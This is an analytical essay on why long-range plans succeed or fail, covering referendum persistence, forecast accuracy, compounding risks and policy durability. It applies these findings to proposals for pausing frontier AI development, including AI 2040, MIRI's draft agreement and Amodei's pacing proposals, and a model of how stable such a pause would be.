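Research on national leaders shows the difference between influence and control more clearly. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied what happened to economic growth when leaders died in office. Growth varied more than usual around these deaths, so leaders evidently mattered. But the average change was close to zero, because growth was about as likely to worsen as to improve. They also compared 59 successful assassinations with 239 failed attempts and found that success could have substantial political effects. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so long-range planners can hardly count on it.

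### How long narrow wins last

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, followed more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900 to see how long each policy lasted. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces his summary.

Freitas-Groff used votes that fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. A policy that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, and small accidents can decide which of them passes. Economists call a comparison across such a threshold a *regression discontinuity design*. The effect of passing after *t* years is

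effect(t) = share in force if narrowly passed − share in force if narrowly defeated

After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the defeated policies passed later, mostly within the first few decades. Someone who looked only at the policies that passed would therefore overestimate the effect of the original votes by about a factor of two.

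The gap was more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years, so a narrow win added, on average, at least 40 years in force during the first century. Freitas-Groff thought the full figure was probably 100 years or more, because the gap was closing slowly after a century. That estimate is much less certain, since it extends the trend beyond the data, and only referendums held before the mid-1920s could have reached the age of 100. Charities had often assumed that winning a policy campaign brought the change forward by only about five years, which now looks far too low even with this uncertainty.

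Policies seemed to last because people stopped paying attention after the referendum and nobody made the effort to reverse the result, not because voters had come to like them. Policies that affected more people or got more news coverage beforehand were less persistent. Politicians can adjust taxes and bills in Congress by degrees, and these often passed in a weaker form after an initial defeat, so the first vote mattered less.

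A narrow defeat is also less final if supporters try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local votes on preserving land. Towns that lost their first referendum and tried again did not revise their approach in any consistent way, but voters seemed to respond well to revisions.

Some victories are much less durable. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments expand welfare to calm disorder and usually withdraw the concessions once it ends. Researchers still disagree about how well this describes American welfare policy. If they are right, such concessions may be short-lived because officials can cut a welfare program as soon as the pressure on them eases, while a law passed by referendum stays in force until somebody organises to repeal it.

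## Why success becomes rarer as plans get longer

Nobody appears to have compared plans that differ only in length. The closest evidence is Flyvbjerg's finding that construction projects ran further over budget with each extra year they took. But there are reasons to expect long plans to fail more often: planners predict less accurately the further ahead they look, more things have to go right, other people have longer to undo the result, and mistakes come to light later.

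### Foresight declines with distance

A plan for 2050 depends on guesses about the technology, governments and rivalries of 2050. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested guesses about technology by comparing old forecasts with what happened. The project behind the article drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and was able to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

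Only two of the nine attributes the researchers examined, forecasting method and time horizon, made a significant difference. Shorter-range forecasts and those based on quantitative methods were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A plan with a deadline needs both predictions. Forecasters expected events too late as often as too early, so they did not share planners' usual optimism about timing. Mullins, one of the researchers, specified in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* that the less accurate long-term forecasts were those looking more than ten years ahead.

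It is hard to say how much worse the long-term forecasts were. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quotes Fye and colleagues' conclusion that long-term forecasts did worse than a random guess. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was not convinced by their model of random guessing. He had looked for good studies of forecasts ten or more years ahead and concluded that we can learn little from the existing ones. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few give probabilities, and it is usually impossible to tell how hard the questions were.

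One well-known list of forecasts suggests serious overconfidence. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half arrived in time, although about 80% of those in computers and communication did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90–95% of the 100 to come true, though their wording is ambiguous.

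In a more careful test, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a total of 47 forecasters in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022 and published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

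They used the *Brier score*, the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The benchmark in the table is the score a forecaster would get by giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the event happened.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: benchmark | Borders: all forecasters | Borders: benchmark |
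|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew with time on both subjects, partly for reasons unrelated to forecasters' skill. More countries change in 25 years than in 5, so there is more to get wrong, and the benchmark's error grows too. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was still only half the benchmark's. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third below the benchmark's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth below it at 25. Experts on borders did no better than other forecasters.

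Foresight declines at different speeds in different subjects, and in the study by Tetlock and colleagues it had not disappeared after 25 years. But they chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance of doing well, and they attribute whatever long-range skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Very few countries changed, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each.

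Planning also takes more than forecasting. Someone who foresaw in 1997 that Pakistan would test a nuclear bomb did not necessarily know how to prevent it. But planners don't need to foresee what they can control, which helped Apollo more than the Fifth Generation project.

### Requirements multiply

If a plan works only when every one of *n* steps succeeds, its chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

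where each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To have an even chance overall, each of the ten would need a chance of about 93%.

Long plans tend to have more steps, and they have to stay in force for longer. A treaty with a 97% chance of surviving each year has a 54% chance of surviving twenty years. People tend to underestimate how such risks add up. If a country has a 20% chance of a border change in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who gave a chance of 10% or higher for the shortest period raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this arithmetic requires.

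The best-known use of the formula is in *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's study of a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California. Nearly everyone involved supported the program, but it produced few jobs in its first years. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decisions that required 70 separate agreements. Even with a 95% chance of getting each agreement, the chance of getting all 70 is less than 3%.

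Governments do finish complicated projects, which would hardly ever happen if this arithmetic were literally true. Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982 that officials who fail to get an agreement can try again. If each attempt has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all 70 agreements is about one in six million with one attempt at each, but 57% with three independent attempts at each. Alternative routes also help. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance, has a 35% chance of success if there is one route through each step, and a 90% chance if there are two independent routes, each as likely to work. But retries take time and backup routes cost money, so a short deadline or a tight budget removes much of this advantage.

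Shared causes also raise the chance that every step succeeds. Suppose two governments have an 80% chance of good relations, and each of ten steps has a 99% chance of success if relations are good and a 54% chance if they are bad. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is now 72%, because failures are concentrated in the cases where relations are bad. The chance that all the steps succeed can never be higher than that of the least likely step. Some requirements lower it because meeting one makes another harder to meet. Stricter inspections, for example, make cheating on an arms treaty less likely but can make governments less willing to sign it.

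A plan can look hopeless when a forecaster divides it into many steps and ignores that success at one makes the next more likely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. His win doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was likely to have a better than even chance at the later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calls this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

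A single overall probability can also hide what planners most need to know. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having a nuclear bomb within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of building a bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of building one. The two would disagree about what to do.

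### Later actors undo the work

Tarsney's model describes what happens after a plan succeeds. He asked whether trying to improve the very distant future could be worthwhile if the effects fade, and considered efforts to move the world into a better state and keep it there.

The effort stops mattering in two ways. Something may destroy the better state, or something may bring it about in the world where nobody made the effort. Tarsney calls both *exogenous nullifying events*. A law, for example, stops making a difference when a later parliament repeals it, or when parliament would have passed it anyway. If such events arrive at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the effort is

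EV = p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here *p* is how much the effort raises the chance of reaching the better state, and *v*(*t*) is how much better that state is in year *t*. If *v* is constant and the future is long, the integral is about *v*/*r*. At *r* = 1% a year, that equals 100 years of undisturbed benefit, and at 0.1% it equals 1,000 years.

Tarsney applied the model to a choice between spending $1 million on preventing human extinction and spending it on public health, which he valued at 10,000 years of healthy life. He counted only benefits more than 1,000 years away and assumed that the money would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low figure. If people eventually settle other stars, so that *v* grows enormously, preventing extinction is the better choice as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years.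 The threshold is about once every 80 million years if people stay on Earth.

Nobody knows the rate at which later events undo a plan's effects. Averaging over many possible rates favors trying to influence the distant future, because even a small chance that the rate is very low adds enormously to the expected payoff. Tarsney thinks this makes the case for longtermism fairly strong, but he is uneasy that it may depend on minuscule probabilities.

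His comparison of different kinds of effort matters more for ordinary plans. He suspects that reforms of institutions or values lose their effect faster than efforts to prevent extinction, because people can more easily undo reforms, or achieve them later if the first attempt fails. The lifespans of constitutions fit this. Constitutions have a half-life of 19 years, so a new one provides the equivalent of about 27 years of full effect on average. That figure is too high if the country would soon have adopted similar rules anyway.

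Assuming a steady rate of loss is a simplification. In Freitas-Groff's study of referendums, most of the fading happened in the first few decades. This is probably because any group of reforms includes fragile and durable ones, and the fragile ones are lost first, so the average risk falls. Extrapolating from the early losses would therefore underestimate how long the remaining reforms last.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader case for pessimism in *Future Influence Is Hard*. He argues that someone living a thousand years ago who knew that an industrial revolution was likely within the next few millennia could have done very little about it. They might have helped their family or perhaps their nation, mostly by influencing the next few years or decades. Hanson thinks the same was true at almost any time in history, so anyone who believes that people today can shape the distant future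 needs a concrete reason why today is different. He suspects that people overestimate their influence because talking about the future is a way to show off their values.

Hanson's example is a thought experiment about individuals and millennia, so it is little evidence about whether two governments can keep an agreement for fifteen years, as the United States and Russia did with START. The founders of major religions did influence people for many centuries, though they could not control what later believers did with that influence. Tarsney adds that someone who knew the chances of every possible outcome of every action could almost certainly find a way to steer the distant future. If he is right, the people in Hanson's example lack detailed knowledge more than power, and later events undo so much partly because foresight declines with time.

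In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill argues that the past was unstable for reasons that technology may remove. Rulers died, their successors wanted other things, and inventions and foreign rivals disrupted the existing order. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Its makers would train it to uphold the text, give it control of military and police machines, store copies in several places, and regularly use the original system to check that later versions still upheld the constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do. MacAskill also discusses leaders who live indefinitely and a single power with no rivals left as possible sources of stability.

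A group could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of failure changes from stage to stage. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, only 35% of such governments get through ten stages, which would cover more than 10,000 years. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, about 81% never lose power.

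The argument gives the kind of reason Hanson asked for, but its evidence is mostly about motives. Purges and religious persecutions show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, not that anyone will be able to do so forever, and the technology MacAskill has in mind does not yet exist. Lock-in would also preserve mistakes and bad rulers as effectively as good institutions. If lock-in is possible, it would make the results of a successful plan last longer, but it would not make the plan more likely to succeed.

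### Feedback comes late

A thirty-year plan that produces clear results only every ten years gives planners two chances to correct it before the deadline, compared with 29 if it produces results every year.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted *utopian engineering*, which starts from a blueprint for a whole society, with *piecemeal engineering*, which changes one institution at a time. His examples of piecemeal reform included unemployment insurance. If such a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and the government can adjust it. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result. Popper added that a utopian plan takes so long that the next generation may no longer want its goal, and that the strong central power it requires makes people afraid to report its failures. In 1958, for example, fear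 kept Mao's officials from reporting harvest shortfalls.

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, came to a similar view by looking at ordinary administration. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that officials cannot follow the textbook advice to settle their goals, list every option and work out all the consequences. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, choose one, see what happens and adjust. Lindblom thought this method was sensible as well as common, because officials know most about policies close to those they already have. They also don't need long-range forecasts, since they can make a new short-range forecast before each step.

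Popper and Lindblom argued from principle and example, and neither counted how often gradual reforms succeed. Solar farms and smallpox eradication support their argument, but both were also easier to do well for other reasons.

Critics have found important exceptions to gradualism. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small changes are enough only if existing policy is already fairly good and the problem is not changing quickly. Paul Schulman argued in 1975 that some goals need a large commitment before they produce anything, as with the American space program, where getting halfway to the Moon was worth little. Gradualism is also unhelpful when the first serious mistake would be irreversible, because it relies on surviving one's errors.

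Planners can still collect early evidence about an all-or-nothing goal. NASA tested its rockets and spacecraft one flight at a time, so its engineers had plenty of feedback long before anyone landed on the Moon. Correcting a treaty is harder, because every change may need the consent of all its members. The Montreal Protocol's members dealt with this by agreeing on procedures for tightening its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals as the science improved.

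### Ten cases side by side

The following table compares five successes with five failures from the earlier sections. *Private incentives* are what participants stood to gain for themselves, apart from the shared goal.

| Case | Planned horizon | Whose consent was needed | Feedback | Enforcement | Private incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes** | | | | | |
| Apollo | 9 years | One government | Test flights | Budgets and contracts | Paid contractors |
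| Smallpox eradication | 10 years | Many governments | New cases visible within weeks | Little, with some local force | Vaccine protected each person |
| Montreal Protocol | Decades | Nearly all governments | Air measurements | Trade ban on non-members | Companies could sell substitutes |
| South Korean heavy industry | About 7 years | One government | Export sales | Loss of cheap loans | Profits |
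| START | 15 years | Two rivals | Inspections | Either side could leave | Limited |
| **Failures** | | | | | |
| Great Leap Forward | 15 years | One government | False harvest reports | Force | Farmers lost their grain |
| Fifth Generation | 10 years | One government | Market verdict came late | Ministry funding | Few customers |
| Yaws eradication, 1952–64 | 12 years | 46 countries | Weak once cases were rare | None | Strong for patients, weak for governments |
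| Baruch Plan | No end date | Rival great powers | None, as it never began | Proposed but not agreed | Each side wanted the bomb |
| Aichi biodiversity targets | 10 years | Nearly all governments | Slow, mostly self-reported | None | Profit from clearing land |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is feedback. In all five successes, people could see fairly soon whether the plan was working, from evidence that was hard to fake. Private incentives also favored most of the successes. Planned length does not separate the two groups, since most plans in both were meant to take about ten years, and the Montreal Protocol, one of the longest, succeeded. The number of governments involved does not separate them either, and Mao's plan failed even though his government had more enforcement power than any other in the table.

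This pattern comes from selected cases and does not prove that feedback or incentives caused the results. The cases are famous, and anyone who rates them already knows how they ended, which may lead them to describe a failed plan's feedback as poor. Some goals may also be easier both to reach and to measure, in which case better measurement would not have made the failed plans succeed.

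## AI strategies that depend on a narrow window

Several proposals would slow the development of *frontier* AI (the most capable models) to gain time for research on *alignment*, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Proponents disagree about how much time this research needs and whether the United States can gain enough time without China's participation.

### The AI 2040 plan

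The AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise decisions and that China behaves as it realistically would, including cheating if it would benefit.

The main steps, most of which Astral Codex Ten explains in detail, are:

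1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. Companies stop training new models while the governments negotiate the details.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips by putting inspectors in the few factories that can make them.
3. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers, which the other side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips.
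4. In the early 2030s companies resume training in these data centers. Both governments limit how capable the models may be, and they raise the limit at the same rate. Companies have to disclose their algorithms but don't publish the models themselves.
5. In 2035 development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside data centers with such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades.
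6. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over a few matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human governments keep control of ordinary policy, and development toward superintelligence restarts.

Developing the equipment to monitor the data centers would take another one or two years. The AI Futures Project assumes that each side hides the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, and calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The plan takes eleven years from agreement to restart, so it has little room for delay.

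Under the deal, China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. This would discourage either side from quitting, because each could expect to lose its data centers if the deal collapsed.

The plan would not stop economic growth, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers". AI would take over most office work in the 2030s, and the US government would pay every citizen an annual dividend, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The plan therefore depends on domestic politics as well as a treaty.

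One reader of the announcement objected that researchers could still share discoveries, one of which might let people build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another reader pointed out that the plan includes efforts to slow algorithm research. One of the scenario's authors added that stopping researchers from talking to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A commenter who had worked on the scenario preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily while letting algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

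### MIRI's draft agreement and *A Narrow Path*

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop progress toward superintelligence much sooner. The United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly every other country would eventually join. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up within a couple of years.

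The coalition would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for training with 10²² to 10²⁴. Some models released in 2025, including China's DeepSeek-R1, were trained with more operations than the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (a set of 16 was worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

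Limits on computing power would not be enough, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take the following number after *t* years:

10²⁴ / 3^t

After a little over four years, this falls below 10²², and anyone could train the model without approval. The draft therefore bans research that would make frontier training more efficient. Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. MIRI's team thinks enforcement is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

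Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and the coalition could take stronger measures to disrupt a project. Conditions for lifting the halt could include years of success in alignment research, expert consensus that the field's methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

The 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers. Leaders who suspected a secret project might also have to choose between trusting the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so MIRI's team suggests starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

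The London campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The paper calls on governments to act immediately to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They would license the most powerful models and ban some kinds of AI, such as systems that improve other AI systems. A treaty would then create a joint research laboratory, a tribunal and an international commission to oversee AI, to keep rivalry between countries from undoing the restrictions. In the final phase, scientists would develop the knowledge needed to build highly capable AI that stays under human control.

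### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a slowdown that the United States could begin alone. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development, and in November he published a second essay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles that Amodei wants in legislation:

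1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test and audit them.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit keeps AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors.
5. Companies pace the development of frontier models.

As a speed limit, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, but considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

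In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate something like the AI 2040 plan or MIRI's agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

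The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an essay by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The United States could use that lead for safety work if a few extra months are enough, but if the work takes many years, no purely American slowdown can last long enough.

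The four proposals ask for very different commitments.

| Proposal | Who must act | By when | For how long | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040 plan | The United States and China, then other countries | 2029 | 11 years, including a five-year pause from 2035 | Restart around 2040, once AI is aligned |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China, then nearly all countries | As soon as political will exists | Possibly decades | When alignment research and other safeguards are good enough |
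| *A Narrow Path* | National governments, then international bodies | Immediately | 20 years | Development of powerful AI under human control |
| Amodei's proposals | The US government and frontier companies | No fixed date | Open-ended, with waits of perhaps 60–90 days between models | No stated end |

### How a pause gets harder to keep

A pause may become less stable even if both sides keep their promises, because computing power keeps growing. The economist Li Gan (2026) modelled this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI once it can automate machine-learning engineering, but they continue safety research and keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

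If the follower secretly restarts on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original six-month lag because 81% of its progress came from ideas spreading from the leader, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If it waits a year before restarting, it has more computing power and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

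Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to cooperate. In the example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover cheating, in findings per month, and *w* the number of months available to respond. The chance that a cheater escapes is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

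2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below this, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

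Other assumptions give different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
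| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation less likely to end in catastrophe and therefore more valuable to both sides. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8, because by then a cheater could no longer catch up before the example's pause ends as scheduled at month 36.

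The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and had no data from which to estimate them. The model also assumes that:

- the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, however long the pause had lasted;
- monitoring never produces false alarms;
- inspections cost money but reveal no military secrets, although Coe and Vaynman considered such secrets a main reason why arms control is rare;
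- falling behind even temporarily is a serious loss, although in this example the leader would still be first to build AI better than any human scientist if it restarted on schedule.

The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. Gan's payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the simulation behind the model gives 80%. With the simulation's risks, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter the other country.

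Deterrence is also a low standard for an agreement about superintelligence. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times the highest level either country would accept. An agreement could therefore deter governments that weigh the consequences as Gan assumes and still offer little protection against one that miscalculates.

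The AI 2040 plan's five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months, but this doesn't show that the plan would fail. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, while Gan's 12 months is only the time needed to overtake a rival six months ahead. The AI 2040 pause would also begin with more advanced AI. Gan found that the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring affected the date most, which is a reason to limit chip production as well as chip use during a pause.

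### How an agreement could end

Finke considered how governments could relax an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI, assuming that China and all NATO members had signed it. A good condition for relaxing it would accurately track the danger, be easy to verify, leave governments enough independence and have worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four.

A fixed end date for limits on AI is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Companies expecting the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing to race. Governments could instead lift the limits after a period without serious AI incidents, but somebody who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might not accept its verdict. If the limits ended only when a particular country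 joined a global AI project, that country could keep them in force by refusing.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal is based on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to study the problem before committing to specific cuts. But Finke would impose limits on AI from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

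A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. This right is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. Finke would drop it if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

These terms would probably make governments more willing to sign, since none would be committing for decades. But a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, would continue until its conditions were met. If alignment takes as long as MIRI's researchers fear, Finke's agreement could end before the work is finished.

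### How AI plans made since 2023 have fared

The record so far consists mostly of voluntary promises by companies, which are easier to make and abandon than treaties. Sixteen companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored how well the companies' public disclosures showed that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security they didn't describe publicly, so these scores could understate compliance.

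At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. Twenty eventually signed, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in 2025.

Publishing a safety framework is much easier than following it when competitors are catching up. Anthropic introduced the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Supporters hoped companies would stop development if tests revealed dangerous capabilities they couldn't yet handle safely. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective by someone who helped write an early blog post promoting such policies, concludes that this now seems unlikely to work. Most other companies adopted looser policies, many of which don't mention withdrawing a model from use. Elon Musk's company xAI may already have broken its own policy, and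 Anthropic has made its policy substantially less strict. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That makes commercial sense, but it means one careless company can weaken another's commitment.

OpenAI also abandoned a plan. In July 2023 it set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

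The retrospective also examines a broader strategy that many people in AI safety were following in 2024, which *Have we already lost?* divides into three steps:

1. Gain time, mainly through companies' promises to stop if their models became dangerous.
2. Build AI systems that can do useful research, and find ways to align or control them well enough to use them.
3. Use those systems to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

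A commenter objected that this was the plan of one group of researchers, not of the whole field. The group invested heavily in Anthropic, in tests of dangerous capabilities and in practical alignment methods. By the standards used for other plans, it delivered much of the work but didn't reach the goal of the first step. AI also advanced faster than many had expected, ambitious attempts to understand how models work internally mostly failed, and a new American administration reversed policies that the plan's supporters had welcomed.

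*Have we already lost?* still answers its title question with no. Practical alignment methods had worked on more capable models than some researchers expected, at least by early 2026, and Anthropic had become competitive with OpenAI. The retrospective also cites public distrust of AI and the survival of most government safety institutes and company safety teams. These developments suggest that people can still influence the outcome, but they don't replace the time that the voluntary commitments were supposed to provide.

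Anthropic postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. This was a rare case of a leading company slowing down without an incident to force it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are usually within a few months of each other.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The effect is probably this small partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. The estimate comes from a group that wants a much longer pause, and it does not measure everything Anthropic is doing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment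 and safety.

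## How far the historical rates apply to AI plans

No group of past efforts resembles a narrow-window AI strategy closely enough to give one success rate for the whole strategy, but each step resembles something people have tried before. Two rival governments have to reach an agreement, check that both are keeping it, and hold to it for about ten years. Researchers have to learn how to make very capable AI safe in that time, and governments then have to lift the restrictions without a disaster.

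| Step | Closest past cases | Their record |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals reach an agreement | Arms control agreements | Rare, but nobody has counted the failed attempts |
| Verification works | Arms inspections | Worked for START, failed to reassure anyone about Iraq; no rate |
| The agreement lasts ten years | Constitutions | 69% |
| Research succeeds in time | Kahn and Wiener's 100 predicted innovations | Fewer than half arrived by 2000, though about 80% of those in computing and communication did |
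| Restrictions end safely | The 1974 pause on some DNA experiments | One success |
| The whole plan | Disease eradication campaigns | One in seven, or 14% |

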